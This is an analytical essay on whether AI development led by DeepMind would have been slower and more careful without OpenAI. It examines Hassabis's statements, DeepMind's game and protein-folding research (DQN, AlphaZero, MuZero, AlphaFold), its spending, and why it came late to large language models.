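# Would a field led by DeepMind have built general AI more slowly and more cautiously?

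## What is the case for a slower world led by DeepMind?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, owned by Google. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build general AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. Hassabis, who has led the laboratory from the start, had already been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist. He told investors that the company would first solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he recalled in a talk at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026). "But we really meant it." By "everything else" he meant the big open questions of science and medicine.

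DeepMind's founders started with a couple of million dollars and paid themselves nothing. In 2014 they sold the company to Google and asked in return for an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology. From 2015 they also negotiated with Google about making DeepMind semi-independent, in talks known internally as Project Mario. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

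For most of its first decade, DeepMind followed a science-first strategy, working on games and then on scientific problems rather than consumer products. Its signature method was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a reward, such as winning a game. This work produced AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It also contributed some of the ideas behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

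Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. It became famous for large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both run on them. OpenAI's bet on these models rested on the scaling hypothesis, the view that making simple models larger, with more data and computing power, is enough to produce much more general ability. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started the commercial race that Google DeepMind is now in.

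### The argument, step by step

Would things have gone more slowly, and better, if OpenAI had never existed? That is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past event not occurred. The case for answering yes is a chain:

1. DeepMind's leaders preferred science to products, so they had little reason to rush anything to the public.
2. They took the dangers of general AI seriously and asked for safeguards.
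3. When OpenAI began, DeepMind was ahead of everyone else.
4. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have stayed ahead, and nobody would have forced its pace.
5. Its leaders would then have gone on slowly and carefully, and the world would have been safer for it.

The steps in this argument are reasonable. On the preference for science, for instance, Hassabis says in a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that he found he worked best as a scientist, forming hypotheses and testing them, though he adds that he is also very practical and wants real-world impact. But the conclusion holds only if all five steps do. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The steps are not really independent and the 80 per cent is invented, so the figure only illustrates how quickly a series of likely steps can lead to an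 unlikely conclusion.

According to Fortune's summary of an interview with Hassabis in February 2026, DeepMind's sale to Google inspired Musk and Altman to join forces. If so, OpenAI was partly a reaction to DeepMind's success in finding a rich owner. Anyone who imagines a world with the sale but without OpenAI has to explain why no other worried or ambitious billionaire would have reacted the same way.

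Without a rival, DeepMind would have had less reason to hurry, but that alone would not have given it a reason to wait. Hassabis had his own reasons to press on. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of a recent biography, describes the book's narrative as centred on his hope of making DeepMind the first company to create AGI. He may also have wanted to be careful, but the claim that DeepMind would have been slow is a guess about which aim he would have put first when the two conflicted.

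### Slower to build, slower to release, more careful

People who make this argument often don't explain what they mean by "slower." The word can mean at least two different things, and they usually also claim that the field would have been more careful.

Slower capability means that powerful systems are built later than they actually were. If no laboratory had built a model as strong as the one behind ChatGPT until 2030, that would count as slower capability, even if the developer had released the model immediately.

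Slower release means that laboratories build the systems just as soon but the public gets them later. Suppose a laboratory built a model in 2022 and kept it in-house until 2030 while building stronger ones. Outsiders would see little progress in those years, but the work would be as advanced as if the model had been released, and perhaps much more advanced than any government or journalist knew.

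More care at each step means more testing, better security, more effort to understand why a system behaves as it does, and a willingness to stop when the results are bad. A laboratory could do all of this on either timetable, or on the actual one, and still finish first. It could also be slow for reasons unrelated to care, such as backing the wrong method or failing to recognize that it had a product.

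So evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. If DeepMind kept a chatbot in the laboratory, that is evidence of slower release, but if anything it counts against slower capability, since the chatbot existed. If DeepMind spent years on Go while language models were the quicker route, that suggests slower capability but is not evidence of care. The science-first strategy also did not always mean holding results back. DeepMind put AlphaFold's predicted structures for some 200 million proteins into a free public database, although Hassabis says in the Stanford talk that keeping them proprietary would have been hugely valuable.

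The claims interact. Public success brings in money, and money buys the computing power for the next model, so slower releases can lead to slower gains in capability some years later. Hassabis gives a similar account. He says the dynamic changed because language models turned out to be a commercial technology that companies could scale up with engineering and money. Being careful can also take time. But anyone who relies on these causal links has to argue for them.

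### What Hassabis says he wanted

In August 2025 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that, given his way, he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more things like AlphaFold. In April 2026 the interviewer Cleo Abram read the remark back to him and asked what the world had gained and lost by not doing so. Two transcripts of his answer are available, a near-verbatim one by the transcription service Cockatoo and a tidier one by Versolexis, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO*.

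He elaborated on the remark rather than retracting it. In his ideal world, the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI in an effort like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly, and would make sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", which he thought reasonable given the stakes. In the meantime, researchers could build narrow, single-purpose systems like AlphaFold, and people could benefit from the medicines and materials that resulted. At Stanford he described much the same plan as what he would have done with "a magic wand", though with a delay of about ten years.

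In terms of the three claims, Hassabis is wishing for more care, and he accepts that capabilities would advance more slowly as a result. He wants slower release only for the general systems. He is also describing a shared institution, whereas the chain of argument, even if every step holds, leads to a world in which DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, reaches AGI slowly and by itself.

He is also less hostile to early release than the *Guardian* remark suggests, which weakens the case for holding back insofar as it relies on his preference for the laboratory. He told Abram that the race has brought faster progress, and that ordinary people now use systems perhaps three to six months behind the ones in the laboratories. He thinks it is probably better for society to encounter AI gradually than to have AGI arrive suddenly, and that in-house testing, however good, can't replace having millions of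 people try a system.

In explaining why the careful path failed, he gives OpenAI a "fair play" for scaling the technology up and releasing it, but the cause he puts first is that language was easier than anyone expected. He and his colleagues had thought that machines would need another one, two or three breakthroughs before they could handle concepts and abstractions. Transformers, the network design that Google researchers invented, turned out to be enough with some reinforcement learning on top. If he is right, the trouble for the careful path was a fact about the technology that somebody could have discovered even if OpenAI had never existed.

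The dates are also awkward for the case. DeepMind's founders thought in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years, which would mean 2030, and Hassabis said on the company's podcast that the project was on track, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on the episode. At Stanford in 2026, amid what he called perhaps the most ferocious competition there has ever been, he predicted AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. By his own estimate, then, the race has not brought AGI forward from the founders' original date. His remarks fit two explanations. The original schedule may have been far too optimistic, and only the money the race attracted has kept it achievable. Or DeepMind, left alone with its plan, might have aimed for roughly the same date, and the extra decade would have come only from a CERN-like project that nobody built.

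### One leader in a bunker

Mallaby (2026) describes an older form of this wish in *The Infinity Machine*, the biography that Knowles reviewed. He reports that Hassabis, like many people who worried early about superintelligence, assumed that safe AI was most likely if a single project built it. Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario. In plainer terms, there would be a single leader, one laboratory so far ahead that no rival forces it to hurry. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded, bunker-like research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a boy whom the military trains in secret to save humanity. By his account, the idea came up in conversation from time to time, which falls well short of a plan.

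Speaking at Stanford, Hassabis described the present situation as a prisoners' dilemma. Every laboratory would like the others to be careful, but one that spends six extra months on testing loses ground to any competitor that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut the testing short even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A laboratory two or three years ahead could spend those six months on testing and still be in the lead.

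That accounts for competitive pressure, but it leaves out a leader's own impatience and pressure from an owner who wants revenue. The models Hassabis cites also differ more than he acknowledges. CERN is open and shared by many governments. The Manhattan Project was secret and belonged to one government at war, and its scientists worked at great speed because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, so it is a strange model for unhurried science. Both models depend on the best people agreeing to join. By the end of 2015, after a safety meeting at SpaceX that year, Musk and others whom Hassabis had hoped to keep as allies were backing a competitor.

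### How far to trust the sources

Hassabis made most of his comments about the slower path in 2025 and 2026, when the race was under way and he was running one of the laboratories in it. By then he could express regret easily, because nobody could ask him to deliver the slower world. It also makes DeepMind look better to say that it chose restraint than that it missed the most important product of the decade.

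Hassabis had expressed at least part of this preference before ChatGPT came out, however. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls an interview in November 2022, a few weeks before the release, in which Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise that they are holding dangerous material. Earlier, in an episode excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind might have a responsibility to hit pause at some point. "Potentially," he said, and imagined a pause near the approach to AGI, when top scientists would come together, "Avengers assembled", and try to prove things about the systems mathematically. These remarks are good evidence that he wanted care before he had lost anything to OpenAI. They are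 weak evidence that he wanted a decade's delay, because he described only a possible pause near the end, and they leave open whether DeepMind would have stopped by itself or only if everyone did.

Hassabis told Abram that when ChatGPT came out, DeepMind had "fairly equivalent systems at the time". The phrase is in Cockatoo's transcript but not in the Versolexis one, whose editor seems to have cut it. He went on to say that people who build such systems see the flaws so clearly that they don't realise others would find uses for them. That describes a misjudgement about demand, although the first remark sounds like restraint when taken alone. The admission of misjudgement is probably the more believable half of his answer, since it does him no credit.

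Readers depend heavily on Mallaby for the inside story. He talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed rivals, former mentors, business partners and an estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The Council employs Mallaby, so its praise of the book is weak evidence of the book's quality, but the range of people he interviewed does provide a check on Hassabis's account. The timing is a bigger problem. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarizes an interview with him and is not a strong source, says he pitched the book in the week ChatGPT went viral. If that date is right, what Hassabis told him for the book about the bunker and the single leader was recalled after the vision had failed. The digest also dates Hassabis's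 complaint about rivals parking their tanks in his front yard to that week, while Mallaby's book words the complaint differently and dates it some months later.

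## Were games and protein folding a detour from general AI?

DeepMind's researchers wrote their papers before anyone knew how the decade would turn out, which gives the papers one advantage over the founder's interviews. If work on games and proteins led DeepMind away from general AI, its science-first strategy slowed progress in capability, whether or not anybody intended that. But the strategy is weak evidence that DeepMind on its own would have been slow if that work led towards general AI.

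### Learning from the screen

DeepMind started with Pong, the simplest of the Atari video games, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. Until then, Hassabis said at Stanford, researchers had used reinforcement learning mostly for toy problems such as grid worlds, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on anything bigger. For months the company's program kept losing 21–0 while the money ran down, and Hassabis began to wonder, according to McDowell's transcript, whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which could have been luck, and after that it started winning games.

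This work led to DQN, or deep Q-network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN received the picture on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick actions. Nobody told it the rules or where the ball was. It learned in a loop:

1. The program takes the last four frames of the game and shrinks them to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels.
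2. A neural network reads the images and outputs one number for each possible action. The number, called a Q-value, estimates all the points the player will win from then on after taking that action, with later points counting for slightly less.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Some of the time it acts at random, so that it comes across moves it would otherwise never try.
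4. It stores what happened in a memory of the last million frames and trains the network on random samples from that memory. Successive frames are so alike that training on them in order could make the network unstable.

In training, the program adjusts each Q-value towards a target, *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*). Here *r* is the reward that followed the action, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number that shrinks later rewards. The target is therefore the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action, shrunk by γ. The program corrects each estimate using another made one step later, when it has slightly more information.

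The average scores on the first seven games were uneven. The human scores come from an expert who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

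DQN beat the expert at three games. It did badly at the last three in the table, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the need for strategies that extend over a long time. But they cared more about using the same network design and settings for every game than about any single score. They made one exception, for Space Invaders. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but at that rate it couldn't see the game's blinking lasers, so they had it look at every third.

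Two years later DeepMind published a larger test in *Nature*. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN had outperformed earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games. In more than half of them it reached over 75 per cent of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play scores zero. They called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" of this kind, and suggested that it might one day let a user ask the Google app to "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe". DeepMind had belonged to Google for about a year, so the remark may have been partly for Google's benefit. Still, Hassabis was publicly connecting Atari with a general assistant ten months before OpenAI existed.

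He has since overstated the result. PC Gamer quotes him describing a system that could play Atari games "and be better than any human player", but neither the 2013 nor the 2015 scores support this. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) also found that the advance was smaller than it had looked. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, they built the main assumptions of DQN's network into a much simpler linear system and got competitive scores. Some of DQN's success, then, came from design choices that happened to suit Atari screens. A few games remained hard for years, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), which dates success across a set of 57 games to a paper published in 2020.

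The word "general" is also ambiguous throughout DeepMind's game research. It can describe a method that works on many tasks or a single system that can do all of them. DQN was general only in the first sense, because DeepMind trained a fresh copy for each game, and a copy that had mastered Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. DeepMind's founders meant the second sense by "general AI".

### Go, and then chess without human teachers

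Go, a board game played with stones, has about 10^170 possible positions. The chess programs of the 1990s won by searching through enormous numbers of moves and judging the results with rules handwritten by experts. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that this never worked for Go, because every stone is worth the same and even the best players rely on pattern and intuition. As a student, he had watched the computer Deep Blue play Garry Kasparov and was more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car.

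AlphaGo replaced the handwritten rules with two neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network that picks out plausible moves and a value network that estimates who is winning. A search explores only the promising lines and uses the value network to judge the positions they lead to. The team first trained the policy network to imitate human experts. Hassabis, quoted in RealKM's article of the same title, said that it was trained on 30 million of their moves until it could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, when the previous record was 44 per cent. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. It won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0, a result that people in the field had thought was at least a decade away.

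Hassabis now says that reaching champion level was "an aside" and that he cared about whether the approach would carry over to other problems. AlphaGo alone could not settle that, because it had learned from human Go players and used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when you rotate or reflect the board.

AlphaZero was a better test. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the human games and the tricks specific to Go, leaving only the rules. A single network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Before each move the program plays out many continuations in simulation. It favours moves that the network likes and that it has not yet explored much, and it counts how often it visits each one. Those counts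 form a second, better-considered set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the program knows the true result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is large when the network's first impressions differ from the conclusions of the search. So the network learns to see at a glance what previously took a search to find, and with a better network the next search goes further.

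In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. Against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90 games, lost eight and drew two. At Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 games to 40, though that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

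The researchers used nearly the same settings for all three games, which is good evidence that the method was general within its class. But they trained a separate instance for each game, as with DQN. The class was also narrow, consisting of two-player games in which both sides see everything, somebody wins or loses, and a computer can be given perfect rules to practise with.

### Planning without the rules

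Most real situations have no perfect simulator, and DeepMind's next system, MuZero, was an attempt to plan without one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) says that the need for exact rules had kept planning programs out of "robotics, industrial control, or intelligent assistants".

MuZero learns a model of the game that has three parts. The first converts the program's input into an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. The third takes a state and predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The program can then plan by searching through the predicted results of different sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero searches through real positions.

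Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to predict only the reward, the choice of move and the expected outcome over five imagined steps. The model doesn't need to represent the colour of the sky, for example, if it makes no difference to the score. Earlier systems tried to predict every pixel of the next screen, which wasted computation on details that didn't affect play.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human testers' level, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of them. One method could now play both the video games DeepMind had worked on in 2013 and the board games it had worked on in 2017, whereas earlier programs had used quite different techniques for the two.

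MuZero still learned very inefficiently. The main Atari results took 20 billion frames of experience per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The expert in the 2013 comparison had two hours. A more efficient version of MuZero needed 200 million frames, or about five and a half weeks of play, and scored a median of 731 per cent. Planning also helped less in Atari than in Go, and MuZero's designers suggest this may be because its model of the video games was less accurate. It played the video games well even when it hardly searched, which they take as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of searching during training. The method also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

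AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had to cope with hidden information. Players command armies in real time, see only part of the map and choose from a vast number of possible actions. DeepMind first trained the program on recordings of human games, then had many versions of it play one another in a league, where some versions were there only to find the others' weaknesses. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. StarCraft II was harder and messier than Go, but DeepMind had to go back to human examples to get started. This was something of a retreat after a couple of years of showing that machines could learn without human teachers. With hindsight it was telling, because the companies that build language models follow the same broad order, first training them to imitate what people have written and then applying reinforcement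 learning.

### From Go to proteins

Hassabis says he started the AlphaFold project as soon as he was back from the 2016 match in Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain from a gene fairly easily, but finding a single protein's shape used to take years and expensive equipment. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), his conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take about 10^300 shapes, far more than the number of positions in Go. DeepMind had about 150,000 known structures to learn from, gathered over decades of laboratory work.

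AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, gets from a chain to a shape roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If a change at one point in the chain tends to go with a change at another, the two points probably touch in the folded protein, since a mutation on one side of a contact often survives only when the other side adapts.
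2. A network works on two tables at once, one for the lined-up sequences and one for every pair of points in the chain. It passes information back and forth between the tables, layer after layer. Part of this process encourages consistent geometry: if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
3. A second network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and moves and turns the pieces in space until they form a structure.
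4. The program feeds the result through the networks again several times to refine it. It also estimates how confident it is about each part, which biologists need to know before they rely on it.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids predicted close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

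AlphaFold 2 needed only seconds per protein, so DeepMind could fill its free database of 200 million structures in about a year. The European Bioinformatics Institute hosts the database, and Hassabis claims it has three million users in 190 countries. AlphaFold 2 predicts only static structures, but proteins move and interact, so DeepMind then built AlphaFold 3 to predict how pairs of molecules fit together.

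AlphaFold 2 was a scientific triumph, but it did little directly for general AI. It only predicts protein structures. Hassabis calls it "a specialized hybrid system" that borrows ideas from general systems.

He also describes it as a continuation of AlphaGo, because in both cases a network learns which few possibilities are worth considering in a space too large to search exhaustively. That's true at a high level, but the methods differ. AlphaFold 2 doesn't search a tree of moves or use reinforcement learning. It learned from examples, and its networks rely on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. Its technical ancestry is at least as close to ChatGPT's as to AlphaGo's. Its builders were therefore learning to use the tools of general AI, though for a narrow purpose.

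### A route to part of general AI

DeepMind intended its work on games as a route to general AI. Hassabis calls games "the perfect proving ground" because they are self-contained, a program can practise them endlessly without hurting anyone, and the score shows whether it is improving. The papers confirm that he didn't invent this purpose afterwards. Mnih and colleagues wanted a single agent that could learn as many games as possible, Silver's team put the word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper, and the MuZero team were thinking about assistants.

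It is harder to say whether work on games and protein folding led towards general AI. According to PC Gamer, Hassabis told a Google podcast in August 2025 that "thinking models", language models that work through a problem at length before they answer, were a throwback to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He said that DeepMind had always concentrated on agents, systems that complete a whole task, and that this was "obviously the way to get to AGI". His view has some merit, because reinforcement learning is an important part of training today's reasoning models, and DeepMind did more than any other laboratory to show that it could work at scale.

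But he gave a less flattering account in the conversation with Manyika. He had no doubt that foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, mainly language models) would form the "backbone of any future AGI system". He thought a few more breakthroughs on the scale of transformers or deep reinforcement learning might be needed. On that account, DeepMind's work on games contributed an important part of general AI, but the backbone came from elsewhere.

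The systems built for games and protein folding lacked broad knowledge of the world. AlphaZero could learn chess from scratch because it could play millions of games against itself. Nobody can take a backpacking trip through Europe a million times to see which plan scores best, and it isn't obvious how to score one. Language models avoided this problem by learning from what people had already written.

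Hassabis's criteria for choosing scientific problems suggest the same blind spot. He told Manyika that he looks for an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Go and protein folding meet all three criteria, but holding a useful conversation seemed to lack a clear objective. He was describing how he chooses problems now, and the criteria may not have been formal policy in 2015, but DeepMind's big projects fit them closely. A laboratory that looks for problems with a clear score will tend to pass over open-ended language, however much it wants to build AGI, and any delay this caused at DeepMind would not have been the result of caution.

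### What the work cost

If Go and protein folding were a detour, they used money, chips and people that could have gone into general systems. DeepMind's finances at least show how much money could have been diverted. For 2013, the last year before its sale to Google, DeepMind (2014) reported a loss of £6.56 million and £32 million in cash. By 2016 its administration expenses, which include staff and computing, were £164 million, and DeepMind reported that they doubled to £334 million in 2017. They were £568 million in its 2018 accounts, £717 million in its 2019 accounts and £780 million for 2020, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021). These expenses total about £2.6 billion over the five years.

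Google paid for nearly all of this. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that DeepMind lost £476.6 million in 2019 and that Google forgave a loan of £1.1 billion the same year. DeepMind made a profit of £102 million in 2021, but its revenue is a fee from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) explain that this fee equals its costs plus a margin. Spending is therefore a much better guide to DeepMind's size than revenue or profit.

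DeepMind's accounts don't divide spending by project, so they don't show how much went to Go or how much was left for other work. Total spending grew almost fivefold between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and then jumped again to £1,254 million in the 2021 accounts. This counts against the picture of an unhurried institute, because an owner who spends that much will eventually want a return.

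Computing power is the resource that games did consume. Silver's team used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. At the pace they report, the chess run took a little over nine hours, so a single chip would have needed more than five years to generate the games. They add that AlphaGo Zero had trained for 100 times as long. In OpenAI's 2018 chart of the computing power behind well-known systems, AlphaGo Zero ranked highest, at about 300,000 times the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that started the deep learning boom. AlphaStar also used a lot of computing power, as each agent in its league trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. AlphaFold 2 needed far less, roughly the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. These figures all leave out failed experiments.

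DeepMind was using some of the largest amounts of computing power in the world on board games, but early language models needed far less. In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model in about a month on eight graphics processors, and DeepMind could have found that many without cancelling anything. A shortage of chips may have mattered later, when language models grew, but it can't explain why DeepMind didn't take the lead at the start. OpenAI was also spending heavily on a game while it pursued language, and its program beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019.

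Most of the expense was staff. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* put staff and related costs at £468 million in 2019, about two-thirds of the total, for around 1,000 employees. The game projects look small by comparison. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, the AlphaZero paper 13 and the MuZero paper 12, ten of whom had also worked on AlphaZero. Author lists leave out many engineers, so the true numbers were higher. But one small group formed the core of this research for years, while most of the laboratory worked on other things.

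Still, an average researcher couldn't have replaced David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and DeepMind deliberately put its strongest people together. Its managers concentrated staff on one goal in what it called a "strike team". While a strike team was working on proteins, its members weren't working on general systems, which is the strongest argument for calling the work a detour. It took talent and the leaders' attention away from general AI, more than money or chips.

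The same strike-team method makes it less likely that DeepMind would have been slow, because it is designed for speed. DeepMind beat a champion at Go about a decade before people expected it. It reached near-laboratory accuracy on proteins about four years after Hassabis returned from Seoul, when he says most people thought the problem was ten or twenty years from a solution. Its managers could have assigned the next team to language as soon as they believed that language was the way to AGI.

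## Why did DeepMind come late to large language models?

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and for about three years afterwards DeepMind's managers could have assigned a strike team to language but didn't. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that did most to show how much general ability could come from size. DeepMind trained its first comparable model at the end of that year, announced it a year later and never released it. This delay is the strongest evidence that a field led by DeepMind would have moved more slowly, because it is based on what the laboratory did, whereas the evidence that Hassabis wanted a slower path is mostly what he said afterwards.

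DeepMind may have come late to large language models because its researchers bet on the wrong method, because its leaders were distracted, or because its leaders saw what language models could become and held back on purpose. An outsider can't easily tell which until somebody gets a striking result. Researchers who made a bad bet then change course, and distracted leaders start to pay attention, but leaders who were holding back on purpose would continue to do so, at least while nobody threatened to overtake them. So only a deliberate delay supports the claim that DeepMind would have stayed slow.

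Without OpenAI, a bad bet would still have gained some time, because somebody else would have had to run the experiment that exposed it. But nobody chooses how long such a delay lasts, and it can end suddenly. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, makes this point in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), his essay on GPT-3, by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the only secret worth keeping about the bomb was that it was possible, because a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

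### The bet on size

In Branwen's strong version of the scaling hypothesis, sophisticated behaviour will appear by itself as researchers enlarge a network whose design works at any size, because such behaviour is the easiest way for the network to do well on large amounts of varied data.

This is a strange thing to believe about a program that only predicts text. Branwen's argument for it looks at which mistakes are left as the program improves. He measures them in bits per character, roughly the amount of information the program still lacks about each letter before it sees it. His figures are approximate:

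1. A program that knows nothing needs 8 bits. It soon learns that "e" is commoner than "z" and that spaces come every few letters, which gets it down to about 5.
2. It learns which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work. It now needs 3 or 4 bits, though its output is still gibberish.
3. It learns which words keep company, such as nautical terms in sea stories, and drops below 3.
4. At about 2 bits it has picked up enough word order for its sentences to start making sense.
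5. After that the mistakes are rare and subtle. The program writes that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or describes a character as alive and ten sentences later as dead. Getting every "he" and "she" right might save less than 0.02 bits per character.

People who try the same guessing game get to about 0.7 bits. Branwen argues that a program needs most of what we call intelligence to remove the last fraction of a bit of error, because it must keep track of causes, people and facts. If that is right, anyone who keeps reducing the error will eventually produce a program that can reason.

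In 2019 there were good reasons to doubt this, and Branwen lists several. The method might have needed more text than exists. The network design might have stopped improving at some size. Nobody he knew of had made numerical predictions of when particular abilities would appear. GPT-3 made these doubts less plausible. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Its errors kept falling along the curve OpenAI had forecast. It could also do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it for those tasks.

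According to Branwen, DeepMind held only a "weak" scaling hypothesis. Its researchers expected to reach general AI by finding the right algorithms and rebuilding the mammalian brain piece by piece. Each piece might need enormous computing power, but somebody had to invent it first. This explains why DeepMind was happy to scale up AlphaZero and AlphaStar, which were clever solutions to hard problems, but showed little interest in scaling up a plain text predictor. Branwen expected the programme to take "another decade or two of steady chewing". He thought DeepMind was relaxed about this because Google funded it, and because it believed its talent and private code would keep competitors away.

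Hassabis later said he would have liked roughly an extra decade or two. But Branwen attributes DeepMind's slowness to a theory about intelligence and a secure budget, not to concern about the dangers of general AI. A laboratory that moves slowly because of a theory will speed up once the theory looks wrong.

Branwen was an outsider who worked from published papers and researchers' tweets, so he could have misread DeepMind. But his account fits Hassabis's admission that he had expected to need further breakthroughs. It also fits what DeepMind's researchers told the press when the laboratory announced its first large language model in December 2021. Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on the model, told Fortune that "we don't think that language or scale is the only way to go" and called the model part of a broader portfolio. DeepMind was still pursuing its original approach, with language models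 as a hedge.

### Why nobody at DeepMind built GPT-3

Jonathan Godwin, who used to work at DeepMind, wrote the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* after ChatGPT's technology had reached Microsoft's search engine Bing. He starts by ruling out a lack of ability or resources, because he says DeepMind clearly had both.

The numbers support him. Branwen reports that training GPT-3 took about twice as much computing power as DeepMind had used in 2017 to train a single Go program, AlphaGo Zero. He puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of DeepMind's administration expenses for 2020.

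Godwin gives three reasons why DeepMind came late to large language models. One is that GPT-3 had no clear target. Unlike DeepMind's work on Go and protein folding, it didn't "solve" a problem. Nobody knew beforehand how long to train it before it would count as a success, and the tests of the time didn't capture how eerie it was to use. Hassabis's criteria for choosing problems also suggest that DeepMind was prone to overlook projects without a clear target.

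Another reason is that DeepMind judged itself by academic papers. GPT-3 was mostly a feat of engineering, and comparatively few of its authors had the usual elite background in academic machine learning. Conference reviewers often reject engineering papers for lack of novelty. Godwin thinks an organisation that measures itself by papers in the best journals is very unlikely to put a lot of money into work that might never get into *Nature* or *Science*. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis supports this. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as led by engineers, with a lot of brute force and not much intelligence.

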